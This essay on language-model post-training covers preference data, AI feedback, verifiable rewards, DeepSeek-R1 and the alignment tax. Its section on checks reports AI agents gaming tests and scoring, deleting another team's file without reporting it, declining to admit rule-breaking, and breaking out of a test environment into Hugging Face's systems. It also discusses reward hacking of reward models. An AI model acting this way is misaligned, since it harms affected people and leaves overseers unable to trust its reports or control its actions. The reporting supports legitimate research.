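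The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per comparison. The computing cost about $25. Comparing two long written answers costs far more, because it takes much more time and often some knowledge of the subject.

### Ranked tasks and pass/fail tasks

Comparisons cost money, so it matters when they teach a model more than good examples would. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They trained some models to imitate the better response in each pair, and they trained preference models (another name for reward models) on the comparison between the two responses. They measured how well each kind of model could pick out good responses. An imitation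 model's choice was the response to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

Preference models did much better than imitation on the three tasks where quality comes in degrees and responses can be ranked, and the advantage tended to grow with the size of the model. In these tasks, Askell's team had models choose the better summary, the most sensible continuation of a description of an event, or whichever of two scenarios was more pleasant for the person in it. The two methods performed about equally well on the other six tasks, which had right and wrong answers, such as predicting the last word of a passage or judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

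For the test with computer code, Askell and her co-authors collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with automatic tests. They threw away the original code, had language models write eight new versions of each function, and ran the tests to find out which were correct. One model then learned to imitate correct versions, while another learned to score correct versions above incorrect ones. For each function in a separate test set, the researchers generated 100 versions and checked how often each model's top-ranked version was correct. The two models performed similarly. For some preference models, choosing from a larger pool made the top choice less likely to be correct. This was an early sign of the over-optimisation that can occur when a policy is trained against a reward model.

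The researchers' explanation is that when quality comes in degrees, an imitation model must either train on only the best responses, which leaves few examples, or copy many mediocre ones. A preference model can use all the responses, since comparing even two mediocre ones shows which differences people care about. If a response is simply right or wrong, every correct one is a good example to copy, so imitation wastes much less data.

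The study only measured how well models rank responses, and did not use the resulting scores to train policies with reinforcement learning. The models had also seen a great deal of Python in pretraining, which made imitation unusually strong on the coding task. The researchers noted that their result differed from that of a similar study of mathematics problems, which had used thousands of times less data. The two kinds of task also overlap, since code either passes a test or fails it but can be more or less readable. Still, the pattern fits the argument for RLHF, because comparisons add most where quality is a matter of degree, which is also where it is hardest to write a program that checks the result.

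Askell's team also found a way to train a preference model with fewer comparisons. They first trained it on millions of pairs from public websites, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia pages before and after someone reverted vandalism, and then trained it on the real task. This clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters when only 500 task-specific pairs were available, but it helped less with 5,000 pairs.

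### Comparisons made by AI models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example of RLAIF, in which an AI model makes the comparisons. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but AI judgments replaced theirs for harmfulness. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, had a model criticise and revise its own responses to follow them, and fine-tuned the model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses, and a model judged which of each pair was better according to the principles. Anthropic trained a preference model on these judgments and used it for reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness.

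Using AI models to make the comparisons has since become very common, mainly because it is cheaper. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to $10 or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. He describes AI feedback as the default after some early debate about whether it worked. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) also reports that recent research relies increasingly on AI preference data because human labels are expensive.

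A developer with a fixed budget can buy many more AI-made comparisons than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at $1.30. Their AI-made comparisons, including the text of the conversations, cost one cent each for helpfulness and two cents each for summaries. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by SFT and then by direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses.

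AI-made data did as well as human data or better at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement from AI-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more helped little and sometimes did harm. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human comparisons, too few to help much. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, human data overtook the best AI-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. Splitting the budget between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

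Some of this advantage may not come from the AI judgments. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, when the models that wrote the summaries were much weaker. SFT trained each model to copy the preferred responses, so copying text from newer, stronger models could have helped regardless of who chose it. An AI judge also did the final scoring, and it might favour models trained on another AI's choices. Banerjee's team checked the judge against two of its own members on 50 pairs for each task. These two agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summary pairs. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, though 100 pairs is a small sample.

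AI labels are more consistent than human ones. The model that labelled the training data judged each pair of responses 32 times, randomly varying their order, and on average about 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched its majority choice. A reward model can therefore match AI labels more often than human ones, but this higher accuracy shows only that the labels are predictable. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Taking 32 votes reduces noise but does not remove any consistent bias.

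*Too Good to Be Real?* summarises research that has found several such biases in AI judges, which tend to favour longer responses, responses in a particular position, and text from models of their own family. The study also compared AI preferences with people's behaviour on online platforms. The preferences did not reliably match what users engaged with, and may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation. Engagement is a poor measure of answer quality, so the mismatch does not prove that the AI judges were wrong, but it does show that a judge can be self-consistent and still differ from the people it stands in for.

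It is unknown how much of the preference data behind the leading models is AI-generated. Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for SFT, but says the picture is mixed for preference data. Academic studies find that AI comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. More recent work he cites favours having people judge the hard cases and AI models judge most of the rest.

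## When a checkable reward works better

A reward model predicts how a judge would choose. For an arithmetic problem, a program can instead compare the output with the correct answer. A score that a program computes by checking the output against a known answer or a set of tests is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

There are strong reasons to use such a check when one exists. Human judges often disagree and may prefer a confident wrong answer, but a program that checks for the right number returns the same result every time. The right answer also stays the same as the policy changes, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

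### Eight answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that suits this kind of reward. Suppose the question is 17 × 24.

1. The policy writes eight answers, each with its own working. They differ because sampling is random.
2. A program finds the final number in each answer and compares it with 408. Two answers match and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0.
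3. The program works out how far each reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This number is called the advantage.
4. The optimiser makes every token in the two right answers more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage.
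5. The updated policy answers the next batch of questions.

The size of the push depends on how many of the eight are right:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure produces a large update. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time, which usually means a capable base model and questions of suitable difficulty.

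PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, also compares each reward with an expected reward, which it estimates with an extra network, usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. But it gives every step in an answer the same credit, which is as crude as rewarding whole rallies in Pong. If two mistakes in the working cancel out and the answer is still 408, the optimiser makes both mistakes more likely.

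### Tülu 3: a last stage for mathematics

The name RLVR comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then with direct preference optimisation on comparisons, and finally with RLVR. They used RLVR for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. The comparisons mostly covered what no program could score, and many of them compared the SFT model's own responses with those of other models.

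Preference tuning made the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, much better liked but slightly worse at mathematics, and RLVR then more than made up the loss. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after preference tuning and 67.3 after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with another model's, its score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 with preference tuning, and RLVR added only 1.6 points.

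RLVR slightly lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 97.2 to 95.9, though a difference that small may be noise. Averaged over all the tests, including those for safety, preference tuning added 2.1 points and RLVR added 1.1. At the end of 2024, RLVR looked like a useful final step for improving a few skills.

### DeepSeek-R1: the check as the main method

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mostly on checkable rewards in training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. They suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried, because such examples often leave out the steps where a person reflects on the work or verifies it.

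R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran code against a set of tests. For format, the model had to put its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the researchers ran 10,400 steps, so the program checked about 5.3 million answers.

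On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this.

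Guo and colleagues trace the ability partly to the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. This is close to Lambert's idea of elicitation, although the term seems to understate a rise of 62 points.

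### Where DeepSeek still needed preferences

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its reward did not cover. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base model in four stages.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
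|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

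The second stage used the same checks as R1-Zero plus a reward for the share of words in the right language, which a program can also count. This language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points. It did little to improve the scores in the two right-hand columns, where an AI judge compares responses, and the ArenaHard score fell.

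In the last stage, a program still checked mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored everything else. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the data so that preferred and rejected responses were about equally long. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

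The researchers used the checkable reward for thousands of steps, but they added preference rewards only for the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. They found that using preference rewards for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. They had kept reward models away from reasoning tasks for the same reason, and because retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computing.

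The last stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but under 2 on AIME. The two larger gains may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format. The policy was therefore trained on the preferences of a judge much like the one that later graded it.

### The argument from experience

R1-Zero's success fits the more ambitious thesis of "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In RLHF, a judge rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits what a system can learn. If a policy finds a strategy better than any the judge knows, the judge may mark it down, and training will then remove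 it. A panel scoring Go moves by eye might well have marked down AlphaGo's Move 37.

One proposal is to base rewards on what happens in the world. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, gives the example of a health agent that observes whether its user's sleep has improved. The proposal applies well beyond mathematics and code, because many things people care about have some measurable effect.

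The ceiling is often well above what the judges can do themselves, though, because they can recognise work better than their own. DeepSeek's results give some support to a related worry, that human examples hold a model back. R1-Zero, which was trained without them, scored 88.1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 75.8 on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the finished R1 scored 78.8 and 71.5. But R1 did better on AIME and far better in competitive programming, so human examples did not hold it back in every area.

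Outcomes can also be slow or hard to measure. A health agent has to wait days or weeks to learn whether its advice helped. DeepSeek had a mild version of this problem with software engineering. The tests take so long to run that it did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 at them. For a short story, it is hard to name any outcome to measure except whether readers like it, which is itself a preference.

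*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that systems need signals from what really happened, but objects to treating reward as the whole of learning. People also learn a great deal from what others tell them, and an account centred on reinforcement learning leaves this out. The objection is fair, though it applies less to actual models, which are pretrained on human text before they receive any reward.

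A more serious reply is about control. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will resemble MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2019, more than today's language models. It strongly disputes their view that it is straightforward to get such systems to follow human commands or care about human welfare. Someone still has to choose the measurement, and an agent rewarded for recorded hours of sleep, for example, could do well by recommending sedatives.

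### A check is a written reward

Any reward that a person writes down has this problem, including a test suite. The suite covers only what its programmer thought to test, so a model can pass it without doing what the user wanted, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored points without finishing the race. Checking answers with tests removes the mistakes a judge would make, but it doesn't fix mistakes in how the goal was specified.

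In the mildest version, the checker expects the answer in a fixed format and marks a right answer wrong if the model writes it differently. Training then raises the score partly by teaching the format, and the gain looks like better reasoning. Format errors can also make a model look as if it has lost an ability. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one published reasoning model scored 0 on questions about diagrams, while a similar model without the reasoning training scored 68. The reasoning model probably kept some ability to read diagrams but answered in the wrong format.

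Models that act as agents, using software to carry out a task, can go further and cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures how often they do so in ordinary tasks with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it opened to the public in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker has 25 scenarios, in which an agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

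Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% by the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% by Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% by Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

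These figures describe finished models, and Gray Swan does not know how each was trained, so they cannot show that verifiable rewards caused the cheating. They do suggest that capable agents need not cheat often, since some of the strongest models cheat least. CyberScoop reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), using different tests, found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that the institute's researchers suspect training and alignment methods are responsible.

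AISI's own *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When users challenged the models about it, fewer than half of the replies admitted that breaking the rules was wrong. Gray Swan used different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so the gap between AISI's 12.6% and Gray Swan's 0.8% does not measure progress between generations of OpenAI's models.

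Developers can penalise cheating, but the penalty only works when somebody detects it, and a model that cheats undetected still gets the full reward. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* predicts that companies will probably fix cheating in models like OpenAI's o3 very soon without new ideas, because if training can teach a model that right answers are good, it can teach in the same way that lying and cheating are bad. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating suggests that a large reduction is possible.

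What a model learns from this may affect its behavior outside the task. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study of August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

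### Other abilities still suffer

A model can lose abilities that the check does not cover, even when the check is perfect and the model does not game it. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on reasoning problems alone. Seven of its nine test scores rose, some by a lot. Its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, rose from 26.3 to 40.7. But its score for segmentation, which means marking the part of a picture that a description refers to, fell from 65.1 to 57.6, and its score for reading text in images fell by about one point.

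The researchers left out the KL penalty that usually limits how far a policy drifts, so this experiment shows what happens without a common safeguard. They note that recent projects often weaken or remove the penalty to let the policy explore. DeepSeek used a light penalty and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the policy's full distance from its starting point. Training also computes the penalty only on the current task's prompts, so a policy can stay close to its reference on mathematics problems and still change its behavior on pictures.

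Published models show the same pattern. When Phan's team tested open reasoning models on perception and robustness, most did worse than the models they came from. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which its developers had trained on both verifiable and preference rewards, scored close to its starting model. Phan's team suspects that the broader mix of rewards preserved its abilities, but this remains a guess because the developers have not published the details of the mix.

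A model can even forget within the subject it is practising. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found that during RLVR a model stops solving some problems from its own training set that it had solved earlier, even as its overall accuracy rises. The model loses more when there is a longer gap before a problem reappears in training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked gains and losses separately in mathematics and coding, and found losses that a rising average had hidden and that later training did not recover.

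A model trained with a check instead of human preferences can therefore still lose earlier abilities. Training pushes the model to improve at what the reward measures. Abilities the reward doesn't measure can get better or worse by accident, whether the reward comes from a test suite or a reward model.

### Rubrics and written principles

Many tasks are harder to check than a sum but easier to check than a story. No program can check a reply to someone who asks about a bad headache, but a doctor could list much of what a good reply contains. Since 2025, researchers have turned such lists, called rubrics, into rewards by having a language model grade each response against them.

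Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for asking about warning signs, 3 for stating a safe dose of painkiller and 1 for plain language. A reply that asks about warning signs in plain language but leaves out the dose gets 6 of the 9 points, a reward of 0.67. GRPO can use this number as it uses a 1 or a 0. Because replies can earn partial credit, eight imperfect replies will seldom all get the same reward.

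Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an earlier, related method, used written principles to compare pairs of responses. A rubric is usually specific to one question and scores one response at a time. DeepSeek's safety model falls between the two, because it learned from 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

People can read a rubric, so if the reward for a reply is too high, a developer can see which item it passed and change that item without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But the rubric's author can forget something important, as with any written rule, and the model that applies it can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers warn that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and a checklist reduces this problem without removing it. For example, "Asks about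 warning signs" is harder to fake than "is helpful", but a reply could still ask in a perfunctory way and get the 5 points.

In practice developers mix the methods. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe RLHF as still dominant for alignment, with verifiable rewards improving step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek's last stage applied the same division inside a single training run. Sorting tasks by what can be checked gives roughly the following:

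| Task | Reward that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | Comparison with the answer | Cheap and consistent, though it ignores faulty working |
| Code with a clear specification | Automatic tests | They run the code itself, but the policy may exploit anything they leave out |
| Instructions about length, format or language | A program that counts or matches | The user's condition is already a rule |
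| Changing files or systems as an agent | Tests of the result, plus a review of the actions taken | The goal can be reached by harmful means |
| Medical or legal questions | A rubric written by experts and marked by a model | Experts can list much of what matters, but a program cannot recognise it |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Written guidelines applied by a model | The developer needs a stated policy, and cases vary too much for fixed rules |
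| Summaries | Comparisons under detailed instructions | Quality comes in degrees, and overlap with a reference text is a poor measure of it |
| Stories, tone and everyday advice | Comparisons by people, or by a model checked against them | The standard is what readers want, and they recognise it more easily than they can define it |

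## The alignment tax: what counts as a loss, and how large it is

The alignment tax on a test is the model's score before alignment training minus its score afterwards, where the test covers something the training was not meant to change. If RLHF takes a model from 70 to 60 on reading comprehension, the tax is 10 points. If the score goes up, the tax is negative, which some researchers call an alignment bonus.

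The size of the tax depends on what one counts as the aim of the training. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. RLHF raised the share of these questions that OpenAI's largest model answered both truthfully and informatively from 25% to 75%. OpenAI wanted truthful answers, so this gain was intended and does not cancel a loss elsewhere. A fall in the quality of French translation counts towards the tax because it is an unintended loss.

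The measured loss also depends on whether the trained model is compared with the base model, the model after SFT, or an assistant that already works well.

### Lost ability, extra cost and delay

In a 2022 essay, Jan Leike separated three things that people call an alignment tax: lost performance, extra development expense, and a later release. Each can occur without the others. For example, a prompt that asks a model to be polite may lower the model's scores even though it costs almost nothing to write. Months of human feedback may be expensive without lowering any score.

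Lost performance matters because it gives people a reason to avoid the aligned model. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a method with a high alignment tax might not be adopted, and that future, highly capable systems might then stay unaligned. In their own tests, before they found a way to reduce the losses, GPT-3 was much better at translating French into English than the version trained on human preferences.

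Most customers wanted other things, though, and the contractors strongly preferred the trained models. An alignment tax drives users away only if they lose more than they gain, so the same 10-point loss could drive away one user and hardly matter to another.

### Has the model lost the ability?

Suppose a model's answer to a question is marked correct before preference training and wrong afterwards. Training may have erased the knowledge. Or the model may still have the knowledge but no longer use it in response to that prompt, in which case a better prompt will produce the right answer. The model may also have given the right answer in a form the scoring program did not recognise.

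*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports all these possibilities in a comparison of nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. When asked who was president of the United States, a model specialised in programming might reply and then continue with computer code, and the answer was sometimes inside the code. Such models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a plain question with no examples, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt began with a few worked examples.

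When multiple-choice options were numbers, another group of programming models answered with the number itself instead of the option's letter, which the instructions asked for. Harmon's team had a second language model read the answers to catch such cases. This mostly changed the results for a few outliers, and the general pattern stayed the same.

These checks can show that an ability survives but can't prove that it is gone, because a model that fails with ten different prompts might succeed with the eleventh. Harmon and colleagues warn that a newly wrong answer may only mean that their prompt no longer draws out the knowledge.

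The distinction may not matter to users who just want an answer, since few will try several prompts to recover an ability the model used to show by default. It matters more to developers, because the fixes differ. A parsing error calls for a better scoring program, a suppressed ability may need only a different prompt or a little more training, and an erased ability has to be taught again.

### What InstructGPT lost

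In OpenAI's 2022 results for InstructGPT, the tax grew with each stage of training. The scores below are for the largest model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for a version trained with plain PPO. OpenAI's main InstructGPT model was also trained on pretraining text during this stage, and its scores fell much less.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
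|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer from a passage, or say that the answer is not there | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
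| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

The first three tests give partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. Translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the last three scores are percentages of correct answers.

On SQuADv2, the total alignment tax is 17.8 points, 3.9 from SFT and 13.9 from reinforcement learning. Translation fell by 13.4 points, again mostly during reinforcement learning. On DROP and QuAC, the whole loss came after SFT. On HellaSwag, SFT lowered the score by 5 points, but reinforcement learning recovered nearly 2 of them.

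RTE improved at both stages. It has only 277 questions, so the rise from 61.4% to 71.1% means 27 more correct answers. Even so, the same training can help with one kind of reading and hurt another. The pronoun test has only 104 questions, so its fall of 14 points means 15 fewer correct answers.

OpenAI also ran the tests without examples in the prompt, which helps distinguish suppressed abilities from lost ones. On DROP, the SFT model scored only 15.8 without examples, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With four example passages, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. The model had evidently kept the ability, and SFT had changed what it did by default. After PPO, the model scored 13.1 without examples and 27.8 with them, still 7.5 points below GPT-3. Reinforcement learning had either damaged the ability or made it harder to bring out with examples.

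Some of that remaining gap could come from style. If the correct answer to a DROP question is "25 to 44" and a model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", the reply contains all three words of the answer and six others. A score that penalizes both missing and surplus words would give it about half marks, even though it is correct. Contractors tend to like full sentences, so a model trained on their preferences could lose points on such a test without getting worse at reading. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how much of the tax came from changes in style. The examples in the prompt should have reduced the problem, since they showed the model how short an answer should be.

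### Do larger models pay less?

Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, and the alignment tax was highest for the largest. On SQuADv2, it was 10.8 points for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 for the one with 6 billion and 17.8 for the one with 175 billion. On translation, it was 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4. The largest model started with the highest scores, so it could lose more points, but it also lost the largest share of its score, about a quarter on SQuADv2 and a third on translation.

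Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very mild form of alignment. They began the prompt with 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did significantly worse with this prompt, perhaps because the added text interfered with the task, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, but changing the format of the questions had a much larger effect. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce models' abilities.

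Anthropic tested one of those more intensive methods, preference training, the following year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so that the preference model would learn to score such responses lower. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train language models of several sizes and gave them seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

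Small models got worse on average after RLHF, and the researchers called this alignment tax severe. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no examples and performed about the same when it included some. The larger models beat their base versions on every test except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. RLHF on ordinary conversations also improved models that Anthropic had specialised for programming, presumably because it made them better at following instructions in general.

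Bai and colleagues concluded that studying only small models can be misleading. But two features of their study could exaggerate the advantage of size. Crowdworkers had mostly been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference data suited those models best. The multiple-choice questions also listed the options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results is hard to explain by size alone, since GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. OpenAI trained on written demonstrations first and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, while Anthropic skipped the demonstrations and used preference models of up to 52 billion parameters. OpenAI's biggest losses came on tests where the model had to write an answer and a program measured its overlap with a reference, while most of Anthropic's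 tests asked the model to choose between given options. Any of these differences in training or testing could explain the gap. Larger size seems to reduce the tax but does not guarantee that it will be low.

### Can the tax be negative?

If large models improve at ordinary tasks when they learn to be helpful and harmless, the alignment tax might be negative. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this is already happening. It points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that the leading companies all use RLHF, including some that do not seem to care much about safety, because a model without it could not compete. The essay expresses the hope that alignment methods will improve performance so much that every developer has to adopt them, which would reverse the incentive that worried OpenAI.

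This accurately describes what most users experience, because base models so often fail to follow instructions. But in Anthropic's results, RLHF improved the large models when they were given no examples, and with examples the base models did just as well. So RLHF seems mainly to have saved users from writing examples. That helps ordinary users a lot, but it matters much less to an expert who knows how to prompt a base model and would rather not have the safety training.

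A commenter on the essay raised the more basic objection that the base model is the wrong comparison. People who judge responses for RLHF usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so measuring the loss from harmlessness training would require comparing the finished model with one trained only to be helpful. The commenter expected the helpful-only model to be at least as capable, and pointed out that users often complain about refusals. The essay's authors replied that refusals are a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because RLHF as a whole can be a large benefit even if harmlessness training causes some loss.

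Bai and colleagues found a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more harmless response, and vice versa. Early policies trained too heavily on the harmlessness data advised any user who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. The conflict was milder in large preference models, which learned better from a mixture of the two kinds of data.

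Reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison because a developer can take one that already works and add only safety training. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues did this in a 2025 study called *Safety Tax*. Their models became safer but less accurate on reasoning problems, so this last step clearly imposed an alignment tax.

Other commenters questioned the term itself. One argued that a method which improves a model still imposes a tax if the developer could have bought a larger improvement for the same money. Test scores don't measure this development cost. Another noted that alignment research could make today's models more useful and still leave a safe advanced system harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's authors accepted this point.

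The alignment tax is therefore negative when we compare an assistant with the base model it was made from, at least for large models and everyday requests. A negative tax is much less plausible for the restrictions a developer adds to an assistant that people already find useful, and a careless competitor would be most tempted to leave out those restrictions.

### Why an average can hide a loss

A test score is an average over many questions. If training makes a model forget about one American president and learn about another, its score on American presidents stays the same, but someone who needs to know about the forgotten one is worse off.

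Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers question by question. They count a right answer that becomes wrong as forgetting, and a wrong answer that becomes right as backward transfer, meaning that the new training helped with an older task. The change in the overall score is the second count minus the first.

Here is an invented example with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

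| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong before training** | 12 | 18 |

The model scores 70 both before and after preference training, so the tax is zero by the usual measure. But 24 of its 100 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Some of those changes are luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. Harmon's team assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. Wrong answers then make up a fraction (k − 1)/k of all guesses, so

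share of lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

In the example, 30 wrong answers imply 10 lucky ones, and the model really knew 60 answers before training. The researchers then estimate how many right answers would turn wrong by chance:

chance forgetting = (share of lucky guesses before) × (share of wrong answers after)

This gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3 questions. Subtracting them leaves 9 forgotten questions, which is 15% of what the model had known. The estimate for lucky gains is also 3, so the corrected gain is 9 as well. The correction lowers both counts equally, so it does not affect the overall change.

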